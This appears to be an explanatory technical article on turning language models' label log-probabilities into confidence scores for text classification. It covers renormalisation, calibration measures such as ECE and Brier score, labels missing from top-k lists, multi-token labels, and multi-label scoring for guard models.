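# Label log-probabilities as confidence scores for language-model classification

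## What is a label log-probability, and what would make it a good confidence score?

Text classification means sorting texts into categories from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or one to five stars. For a long time, people trained a separate model for each list. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual method of fifteen years ago, which was to count the words in each document and fit a statistical model, such as logistic regression, to labelled examples. In a spam filter, some words raised the predicted probability of spam and others lowered it. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can do the same job without training on the task. The user lists the allowed answers in a prompt, and the model replies with one of them.

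The model replies with just a word, but first it computes a probability for every word it could produce. A label log-probability is the logarithm of the probability it gives to an allowed answer. Many people use it as a confidence score. An answer of "spam" with a probability of 0.98 looks safer than the same answer with 0.55, so a user may want to accept the first and check the second. Whether the label log-probability is a good confidence score depends on what the user wants confidence to measure.

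### From logits to log-probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In one of the textbook's examples, a twelve-word German title becomes 27 tokens.

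A language model can classify text by predicting the next token. For example, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The two allowed answers form the label set, and the token that stands for each answer is its label token.

The network does not output probabilities directly. For every token *i* in its vocabulary it outputs a logit, a real number *z* with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

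$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that result, which works out as the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens:

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with the logits that the textbook uses in a toy example of its own:

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
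| positive | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| negative | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| neutral | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | −1.91 |
| mixed | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | −2.51 |

A log-probability is never above zero, and zero means certainty. Exponentiating the difference between two log-probabilities gives the ratio of the probabilities. The log-probability of "positive" is 0.30 higher than that of "negative", so the model gives "positive" *e*^0.30 = 1.35 times the probability of "negative". The remaining 0.23 of the probability lies on tokens outside the label set, which in a real vocabulary means all the other tokens the model might have written. Practitioners usually divide each label's probability by the labels' total, which turns 0.44 into 0.44 / 0.77 = 0.57, the renormalised label probability. By the model's confidence, most of them mean the highest of these values, the top label probability.

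### Where the method came from and who uses it

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave the method much of its present form, building on earlier work that put task descriptions into the model's input. Their technique, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), turned each text into a fill-in-the-blank question. After a restaurant review, for example, they added "All in all, it was" and a gap. A mapping they called a verbalizer represented the ratings from one to five stars as "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, scored these five words, and a softmax over only those scores gave a distribution over ratings. To produce training data with little hand labelling, they tuned models on a few labelled examples and used them to annotate a large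 unlabelled collection with these distributions. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the annotated collection. With ten labelled reviews, PET reached 52.9% accuracy on the five-star task, compared with 21.1% for standard supervised training.

In an iterative version of PET, Schick and Schütze preferred to keep examples that the models had labelled with high probability, reasoning that confident labels are usually right more often, even if nobody has checked what the scores mean. This uses the models' output as a confidence score. It relies on the size of the scores as well as their order, because the chance of drawing an example was proportional to the models' score for its label.

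Later in 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied a related idea to a model that generates text from left to right. The researchers showed GPT-3 a question, computed the likelihood of each candidate answer and chose the highest. Longer answers have lower likelihoods because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so for most tasks the researchers compared likelihood per token. On three datasets, they got better results by dividing each answer's likelihood by its likelihood after a generic "Answer:" prompt, which discounts answers that are probable whatever the question. For two-way classification, they labeled the options with words such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. They used the probabilities to choose an answer, not to judge how far to trust it.

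Multiple-choice evaluation still works much like this. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing library computes the log-probability of each option given the question. In content moderation, guard models label a chatbot's input or output, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed the confidence of nine such models from the logits of the label tokens.

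The same method works for model graders, which judge the work of other models. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores an answer by dividing the probability the grader assigns to YES by the total probability it assigns to YES and NO. Using only the printed verdict would reduce this score to a single bit and lose most of the information about which answers are better than others.

Social scientists who use models to annotate text have a similar reason to keep the probabilities. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, estimated regression coefficients from model annotations that they corrected with a small sample of human labels. Using the probabilities of all categories instead of only the top category cut the error by 3.4% to 20.8% under the simpler of two correction methods. Their models wrote the probabilities as text, so the finding is about stated confidence and applies to log-probabilities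 only by analogy. A newer kind of commercial product, the decision endpoint, returns a choice among fixed options with probabilities and no generated text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested the first of these, Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026.

### Confidence in what?

All these users want a number that goes up when the model is "more confident". They could check it against at least three things, which give different results.

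A confidence score can estimate how likely the model's label is to be correct, assuming each text has a right label. Of the texts that get a score of 0.8, the model should label about 80% correctly. A moderator who accepts high-confidence labels without review relies on this.

A confidence score can also be compared with the spread of human opinion. People who label texts for hate speech or politeness often disagree, and not always because of carelessness. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares a classifier's output for a text with the probability that a human annotator would choose each label, estimated from the share of annotators who did. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) similarly compares a grader's distribution over rating tokens with the distribution of human ratings.

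Even a very good model cannot satisfy both standards where people disagree. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call a comment hateful, and that many other comments split the same way. A score of 0.60 matches the votes. But if the majority's label counts as the right answer, "hateful" is right every time, and the score that matches correctness is 1.00. Baan and colleagues showed this effect on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. They built an "oracle" that returned the human vote shares. Measured against the majority label, its accuracy was perfect, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.25 on average. An ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa had a smaller gap, 0.14, although it was right only 74% of the time. So a user has to decide which standard applies before calling a score good or bad.

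The remaining candidate is whether the same model would give the same label if it ran again on the same prompt. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), models labeled distorted patterns of thinking in five separate runs. With GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5, more than 90% of the items had at least one label that appeared in all five runs, which the paper describes as a sign of high model confidence.

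Temperature, a setting that divides every logit before the softmax, complicates that reading because lower values give the leading token more probability. With the four toy logits above, "positive" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the leading token in their example rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. The model and the text stay the same, so only the setting changes how much the answers appear to agree. In the study of thinking patterns, raising GPT-4's temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the agreement between its runs from 0.78 to between 0.71 and 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

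Getting the same label repeatedly is also little evidence that it is correct, since a model can repeat a mistake indefinitely. Rerunning one prompt doesn't show how sensitive the label is to the way the prompt is written. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that small changes in wording or layout shift the probabilities and can flip the label of a text near the boundary between two categories.

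### Calibration and discrimination

Most research on confidence takes correctness as the standard. Even then a score can be good in two separate ways.

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values.

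The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on how many bins the evaluator chooses. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

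$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence *s* than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

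To see how far calibration and discrimination can part, take a model that gives 100 answers at 0.90 confidence and gets 75 of them right. The gap is 0.15, which is plain overconfidence. Now place those answers in an invented set of 1,000 from a task with a long list of labels:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
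| 0.60 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The ECE is 0.27, which is very poor, but the AUROC is 0.95 because nearly all the wrong answers are in the bottom row. Anyone who read 0.60 as "more likely right than wrong" would be badly misled. Sending the least confident half to a human reviewer would still catch 450 of the 475 errors.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another. The model is right 52.5% of the time overall, so if it reported 0.525 for every answer, its ECE would fall to zero and its AUROC to 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn of this weakness in ECE and note that the Brier score avoids it, since only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it. In the invented set, the overconfident model ranks answers well despite its poor calibration, and it has the lower Brier score, and so the better one, at 0.19 against 0.25 for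 the constant model. Replacing its scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 with the observed accuracies of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.10 would lower its Brier score to 0.06 and leave its AUROC unchanged.

Anyone with some labelled examples can recalibrate a score that ranks well, but recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that share the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment. That seems right when a person or program acts on the number itself, but less so when confidence only decides which texts a reviewer reads first.

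Both kinds of failure occur in real systems. Liu and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard classified prompts designed to evade safety rules very well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Ibrahim and Zaki found that on a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev's answers with confidence of 0.9 or above were right 38.3% of the time, against a base rate of 37.1%, so the confidence carried almost no information.

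Developers rarely publish calibration measurements, which could warn users in advance that a model's confidence scores are unreliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration measurements. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was correct.

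## How is the confidence score computed?

Computing a confidence score takes one run of the model and some arithmetic. It is simplest when every label is a single token and the user can see every token's probability. But many commercial services return only the most probable tokens, and many labels are several tokens long. Users then need rules for filling in missing probabilities and combining the probabilities of a label's tokens. The choice of rule can change the score and occasionally the predicted label.

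### From the prompt to the score

Suppose a model has to rate the helpfulness of a product review from 1 to 5. The user first fixes the label set, here the digits 1 to 5, and checks how the model's tokenizer splits each label. Digits and capital letters are convenient because most tokenizers encode each one as a single token. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, checked the five small models that were their main focus and found that each letter from A to J was exactly one token. A scale from 1 to 10 needs more care because some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so "1" is also the first token of "10".

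Next, the user writes a prompt that makes a label the natural next token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of social groups in 59 countries. Before each survey question, they showed the model three solved examples that all asked "What is 1+1?". These taught the answer format without hinting at an opinion, and the correct option had a different letter each time so that the examples didn't favour one position.

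The label does not have to come first in the reply. Models often answer in JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models how much they agreed with health claims and read the probabilities right after the field name "stance". Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, had GPT-4o-mini mark each text 1 or 0 for each of five moral themes and took a probability at each of the five digits. Every probability after the first depends on the digits the model has already written, so the five scores are not independent.

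Suppose the service returns the 20 most probable tokens for the review:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| "3" | −1.43 | 0.24 |
| "5" | −2.81 | 0.06 |
| " 4" (with a space) | −3.51 | 0.03 |
| "2" | −3.91 | 0.02 |
| 15 other tokens, such as "The" | | 0.19 in total |
| All tokens not returned | | 0.01 in total |

Two of these tokens stand for the same rating, so the user exponentiates their log-probabilities and then adds the results. Adding the log-probabilities directly would multiply the probabilities. The rating 4 gets 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48. Karmakar and Chatterjee match tokens to letters after stripping spaces, leading punctuation and bullet marks, and they use the same rule to decide which answer the model gave. With different rules, the confidence could be for one label while the user scores another.

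The ratings found in the list have probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.02, which add up to a label mass of 0.80. The last step divides each by that total. For a label *ℓ* in the label set *L*, the renormalised label probability is

$$\hat{p}(\ell) = \frac{P(\ell)}{\sum_{k \in L} P(k)}$$

This gives 0.60 for a rating of 4, 0.30 for 3, 0.075 for 5 and 0.025 for 2. The rating 1 is missing from the list and for now counts as zero.

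Some researchers skip the division and report 0.48. Karmakar and Chatterjee call the two versions raw and label-set-normalised, and note that papers often report calibration results for both under the same name. Readers comparing published figures therefore have to check which version each one uses, whether or not discarding the other 0.20 does any harm.

### What the renormalised value means

Renormalising gives the same result as a softmax over the label logits alone. Write *Z* for the sum of exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary, so that each probability is *e*^*z* / *Z*. Then *Z* cancels:

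$$\hat{p}(\ell) = \frac{e^{z_\ell}/Z}{\sum_{k \in L} e^{z_k}/Z} = \frac{e^{z_\ell}}{\sum_{k \in L} e^{z_k}}$$

A softmax over the label log-probabilities, which *Instinct vs. Reflection* uses, also gives this result, since log-probabilities are logits minus a shared constant. A user with access to the logits can therefore ignore the rest of the vocabulary from the start. If a label has several spellings, its numerator is the sum of their exponentials. Constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token outside the label set, also samples labels with these probabilities at temperature 1. The division doesn't change the ratio between two labels, so 4 is twice as probable as 3 both before and after it.

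With only two labels, the formula depends on nothing but the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log P(a) - \log P(b))}}$$

In an example from *MoVa*, the token "1" has a log-probability of −0.36 and "0" has −1.20. The difference is 0.84, which gives "1" a score of 0.70. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-label form to check answers the model has already produced. The model receives the question and its answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score for "True" is the confidence.

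The renormalised value is also a conditional probability, namely the probability that the next token is *ℓ* given that it is some label:

$$P(\text{next} = \ell \mid \text{next} \in L) = \frac{P(\text{next} = \ell)}{P(\text{next} \in L)}$$

In 1,000 runs at temperature 1, about 800 replies would start with a rating, and about 480 of those would start with 4. The score of 0.60 is 480 divided by 800. It doesn't predict what ratings the other 200 runs would give if a rating were required, because requiring one would take a different prompt, which would produce different logits.

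Jian and colleagues tested this match by drawing 100 replies per prompt at temperature 1 from four models and comparing each option's share of the replies with its renormalised probability. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions, so identical distributions score 1. The average was 0.980, and the weakest model scored 0.960. Close agreement is expected from the algebra whenever replies begin with an option letter, as the three solved examples encouraged. The result is much less informative about models that begin with a sentence of explanation.

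### Reducing the distribution to one number

A distribution over five ratings holds more than most users need. The usual summary is the top label probability, here 0.60. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, treat a model's report as a pair, the top label and its probability, which in the example is (4, 0.60). They score the pair with a loss that rewards a correct label and applies the Brier score's penalty to the confidence *c*. If the chosen label is correct with probability *q*, the expected loss works out as

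$$-q^2 + (c - q)^2$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model picks the label with the highest *q* and reports *c* = *q*, so the model cannot reduce it by exaggerating its confidence or by choosing a label that is easy to be sure about.

The margin is the top label probability minus the runner-up's, here 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over all *K* labels:

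$$\hat{H} = -\frac{\sum_{\ell \in L} \hat{p}(\ell) \log_2 \hat{p}(\ell)}{\log_2 K}$$

Normalised entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when every label has the same share. In the example, the entropy is 1.38 bits out of a possible 2.32, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.59. *K* has to be the size of the label set. Dividing by the maximum for only the four ratings that appeared would give 0.69, and scores for texts with different missing ratings would no longer be comparable. Qi and Lerman subtract normalised entropy from 1 to get a certainty score, which they compare with the confidence the model states in words.

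With two labels, all these summaries rank texts in the same order, but with more labels the orders can differ. Suppose a second review also gets 0.60 for a rating of 4 but 0.10 for each of the other four ratings. The top label probability is unchanged. The margin rises from 0.30 to 0.50, which suggests more confidence, but normalised entropy also rises, from 0.59 to 0.76, which suggests less. Margin is useful for finding texts where two particular labels might be confused, and entropy for finding texts that fit the whole labelling scheme badly. None of these summaries accounts for 3 being closer to 4 than 1 is, although a mean rating does.

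### Labels missing from the returned list

The rating 1 does not appear among the 20 tokens, but it still has a nonzero probability, as every token does under a softmax. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, found that OpenAI and DeepSeek both returned at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Longer lists help but can still be incomplete. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their models themselves and requested the 200 most probable tokens at each position. All the labels appeared for 99.3% of examples on MNLI, a task with three labels, but for only 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options. Even so, by their measure, the labels that appeared covered more than 96% of the label probability on every dataset. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can avoid the problem by reading the labels' logits directly.

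The simplest fix is to give missing labels a probability of zero, as above. Chen and colleagues give the chosen digit a score of 1.0 if the other digit is outside the top 20. For two labels this is the same rule, since *P* / (*P* + 0) = 1. They then convert the score into the probability of the digit 1, so a "0" with a score of 1.0 should become 0. The paper's example mistakenly reports 1.0 for a text the model marked "0". Copying this error into code would reverse the classification.

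Jian and colleagues instead give missing options a share of the unexplained probability. Let *r* be the probability left over after adding up all 20 returned tokens. If *K* options are missing, each gets

$$\tilde{p} = \min\left(\frac{r}{K},\; p_{\min}\right)$$

where *p*_min is the lowest probability among the options that did appear. They then renormalise over all the options. In the example *r* is 0.01 and one rating is missing, so it gets 0.01, which is below the cap of 0.02.

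The returned list contains a tighter limit than that cap. The tokens come in order of probability, so no missing token can be more probable than the twentieth. If *p*₂₀ is the twentieth token's probability and *u* label tokens are missing, their total probability is at most

$$b = \min(r,\; u \, p_{20})$$

With *m* as the label mass found so far, the true score of a label that did appear lies between two values:

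$$\frac{P(\ell)}{m + b} \;\le\; \hat{p}(\ell) \;\le\; \frac{P(\ell)}{m}$$

Suppose the twentieth token in the example has a probability of 0.002. The rating 1 can then have at most 0.002, so the true score for 4 lies between 0.599 and 0.600. Even someone who had lost the twentieth value could set a limit. The missing "1" and the 15 unrelated tokens share 0.20, and "1" is the least probable of the 16, so it has at most 0.0125. (Each missing spelling counts as a separate token, so a label with two missing spellings could have twice as much.)

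| Rating | Missing rating set to zero | Capped share of the remainder | Missing rating at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

The capped share gives the missing rating five times the highest probability it could have. Using *p*₂₀ as the cap would avoid this, and it is never higher than the original cap because the labels that did appear are among the 20 tokens. The choice barely changes the top label probability here, but entropy is more sensitive to small values, and the capped share raises it from 0.59 to 0.63. Setting the missing rating's probability to zero is a problem for scoring rules that take the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, because the penalty is infinite if the correct rating turns out to be 1.

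The repairs matter much more when the label mass is small. Suppose "4" is the only rating on the list, with a probability of 0.006, and the twentieth token has 0.005. Counting the four missing ratings as zero gives "4" a score of 1.0. If each of them had 0.005, the true score would be 0.006 / 0.026 = 0.23. By contrast, in the *MoVa* example the model marks fairness as "0" with a log-probability of −0.01, or a probability of 0.990. The other 19 tokens on the list and the missing "1" share 0.010, so "1" has at most 0.0005, and rounding the score for "0" up to 1.0 is harmless. A user can tell these cases apart by storing the label mass and the twentieth probability with each score.

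If no label appears, there are no label probabilities to renormalise. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* drops such answers, while Jian and colleagues assign equal probability to every option. Dropping these answers can make a model look better than it is if most of them come from hard cases. Assigning equal probabilities keeps every question in the data but treats a badly formatted reply as an undecided one.

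The returned values can also be placeholders. When Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through its official service, every candidate token had a log-probability of −9999, a probability of practically zero. They couldn't compute graded scores, so they used GPT-4o-mini for that part of the work. Toney-Wails and Wails got usable values from DeepSeek for a different model, so it is worth inspecting a few responses before processing a whole dataset.

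Toney-Wails and Wails wanted to measure the entropy of the whole output, not only of a label set, and needed probabilities that summed to one. They assigned all the missing probability to an extra token called "other". This slightly underestimates the entropy because it treats many different tokens as one outcome, ignoring the uncertainty about which of them would appear.

### Labels of more than one token

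Many label names are too long for a single token. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models of the Llama family, whose tokenizer splits "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES". The probability of "S" alone is a poor score for "SUPPORTS", since many other words start with S. The probability of a full label *y* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, given a prompt *x*, is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

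$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

In practice, programs add the log-probabilities. The paper reports that in rare cases the most probable first token belonged to one label but the other label was more probable overall, so it records both results.

When labels share a first token, the probabilities of all the tokens in each label have to be multiplied. On a scale with the labels "Strongly agree", "Agree", "Disagree" and "Strongly disagree", the first token might be "Strongly" with probability 0.40, "Agree" with 0.35 or "Disagree" with 0.05. After "Strongly", "agree" might have a probability of 0.75 and "disagree" 0.05, with the rest going to words outside the scale. "Strongly agree" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and "Strongly disagree" has 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. The most probable label is therefore "Agree", even though "Strongly" is the most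 probable first token.

Qi and Lerman used the product to separate "Strongly Agree" from "Strongly Disagree" on a seven-point scale. According to their description, they took the other five labels' probabilities from the first token. But "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree" also begin with the same word, so this would give both labels the full probability of "Somewhat". That may explain why the normalised entropy in their results rarely fell below about 0.35, since an even split between two of seven labels has a normalised entropy of 1 / log₂ 7 = 0.36. Qi and Lerman attribute this to small amounts of probability left on the other six labels, but those would have to add up to about 15% even if spread evenly.

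The second token's probability must also be measured after the label's own first token. If the model writes "Agree", the probabilities at the next position are for tokens following "Agree", not "Strongly". Toney-Wails and Wails point out that services return log-probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote. To score a label that begins with "Strongly", the user has to start the model's reply with that word and run the model again, which some services don't allow.

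*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) handles labels that begin with the same tokens by using a trie, a tree in which labels share a path until their tokens differ. Each label's score also includes the probability that the answer ends after the label's last token. Otherwise, the score for "sports" would include the probability of "sports betting".

The product of token probabilities can only shrink as a label gets longer, which is why the GPT-3 researchers usually compared likelihood per token. This length normalisation divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, *n*. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Strongly agree" then rises from 0.30 to √0.30 = 0.55 and overtakes "Agree", which stays at 0.35. Cook and Song also tested a milder penalty that Google developed for machine translation, which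 divides by ((5 + *n*) / 6)^0.6 rather than *n*. Their probability tree instead renormalises at every branch, over the tokens that could continue some label, and multiplies the results.

The four methods give these scores for the example, leaving out the end-of-answer tokens:

| Label | Total probability | Length-normalised | Google penalty | Probability tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
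| Agree | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Disagree | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The tree also favors "Strongly agree", but for a different reason. A fifth of the probability after "Strongly" goes to words that lead to no label. The tree redistributes that fifth to the two labels on that branch, whereas dividing the total probabilities by their sum spreads it over the whole scale. Only the normalized total probabilities measure the same thing as in the single-token case, which is how often each label would appear among replies that consist of a label.

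Length normalisation also raises the scores of labels with predictable endings. Once a model has written the start of a long label, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain, and each of them raises the average. If "Strongly agree" had five more tokens, each with a probability of 1, its total probability would stay at 0.30 but its geometric mean would rise from 0.55 to 0.84. Cook and Song therefore propose decision-only scoring, which counts only tokens at points where labels diverge. This also saves computation, cutting the number of decoding steps by 96% on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels.

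Cook and Song compared the methods on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Averaged over nine models, plain-text accuracy was 0.723 with every method, so reversals like the one above were either rare or helped as often as they hurt. AUROC varied only from 0.754 to 0.764. In JSON, accuracy was 0.713 with total probability but 0.681 with ordinary length normalisation. Decision-only length normalisation reached 0.715, which suggests that the predictable tokens caused the loss.

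Calibration varied more. In plain text, the ECE was 0.223 for total probability and 0.185 for decision-only length normalisation. Part of that improvement is probably a temperature effect. For labels of equal length *n*, dividing the log-probability by *n* is the same as applying a temperature of *n*, which lowers the confidence of an overconfident model. A user who wants that effect can set a temperature directly, without changing the balance between short and long labels.

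Replacing the labels with single letters avoids this problem and needs only one decoding step, but the model then has to match each letter to its label. In Cook and Song's plain-text tests, this lowered accuracy from 0.723 to 0.667, while AUROC stayed at 0.758. For short label sets, the reduced effort may justify the lower accuracy, particularly on a service that returns log-probabilities only for the first position. With full label names, total probability seems the best default, because it is an actual probability and did not reduce accuracy in these tests. None of these methods removes the bias toward labels that are more common phrases.

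### Several labels in one answer

So far each text has had exactly one label, but Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, can assign several. After the verdict "unsafe", it writes a list of category codes such as "S1, S3". The categories aren't mutually exclusive, so each needs its own probability of being present. These probabilities need not sum to one, so dividing them by their total would be a mistake.

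Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared three scores for this purpose. The conditional score is the probability of a category's token at the point where the model wrote it, given everything before it. Llama Guard's tokenizer splits "S1" into "S" and "1", and Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the "1". The joint score multiplies the probabilities of all tokens up to and including the category. The marginal score adds up the probabilities of all possible outputs *T* that contain the category *C*:

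$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{T \ni C} P(T \mid x)$$

Suppose a model writes "unsafe" with a probability of 0.9. It then starts its list of categories with S1 (0.6) or S3 (0.4). After S1 it adds S3 with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise stops, and after S3 it always stops. Taking the most probable choice at each step gives "unsafe, S1, S3". In this output, the conditional score for S3 is 0.70 and the joint score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. S3 can also come first, so its marginal score is 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.74. The joint score penalises S3 for coming second in the list, and the conditional score leaves out the probability that the text is safe. Neither gives a score for a category that had some probability but wasn't written.

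The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so the marginal score needs an approximate search. Praharaj and Kasundra's program follows each branch in turn and adds the path's probability to a category's total whenever the text so far ends with that category. At each step it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a cumulative probability of about 0.99. It abandons paths whose probability falls below one in ten million and ends the others at an end token or a maximum length. The totals are slightly too low because they leave out the abandoned paths.

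They tested two versions of Llama Guard and a general model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 2,300 synthetic texts and on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. AUROC here is averaged over categories and measures how well the score ranks texts that belong to a category above texts that don't. It does not measure how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Dataset | F1, written labels | F1, marginal | AUROC, conditional | AUROC, joint | AUROC, marginal |
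|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Synthetic | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Synthetic | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Synthetic | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.373 | 0.424 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

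The marginal score ranked texts best in every case, and the conditional and joint scores were almost identical. Much of the advantage probably comes from categories missing from the written answer, which only the marginal score can rank. The synthetic texts are weak evidence by themselves, because language models wrote them to break two or three rules each. Praharaj and Kasundra also kept only the texts for which at least two of three other models agreed with the intended labels. The gains on BeaverTails make the result more convincing. Praharaj and Kasundra did not measure calibration, so a marginal score of 0.74 may not mean a 74% chance that the category applies. The search also runs the model along many paths for each text, which they warn may be too slow for real-time moderation.

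## What is lost when probabilities are rescaled to the labels alone?

In the product-review example, the model gave the rating 4 a probability of 0.48, and rescaling raised it to 0.60. Suppose another review gets only 0.0048 for a rating of 4, with a label mass of 0.008. Its rescaled score is also 0.60, although the model would almost certainly have written something other than a rating. A reader can't tell the two reviews apart from their rescaled scores alone.

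Rescaling discards the label mass, *m*, which is the total probability the model gives to the labels. This doesn't change the order of the labels for any one text, but *m* differs between texts, so rescaling can change which texts get the highest confidence scores. Whether that helps depends on whether a low *m* is a sign that the chosen label is wrong.

### The case for rescaling

Label mass depends heavily on how the prompt is laid out. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, put 25,316 multiple-choice questions to about 20 open models in four formats, each with three solved examples. They added up the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D and averaged the results:

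| Prompt format | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, ending in "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, ending in "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instructions, ending in "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
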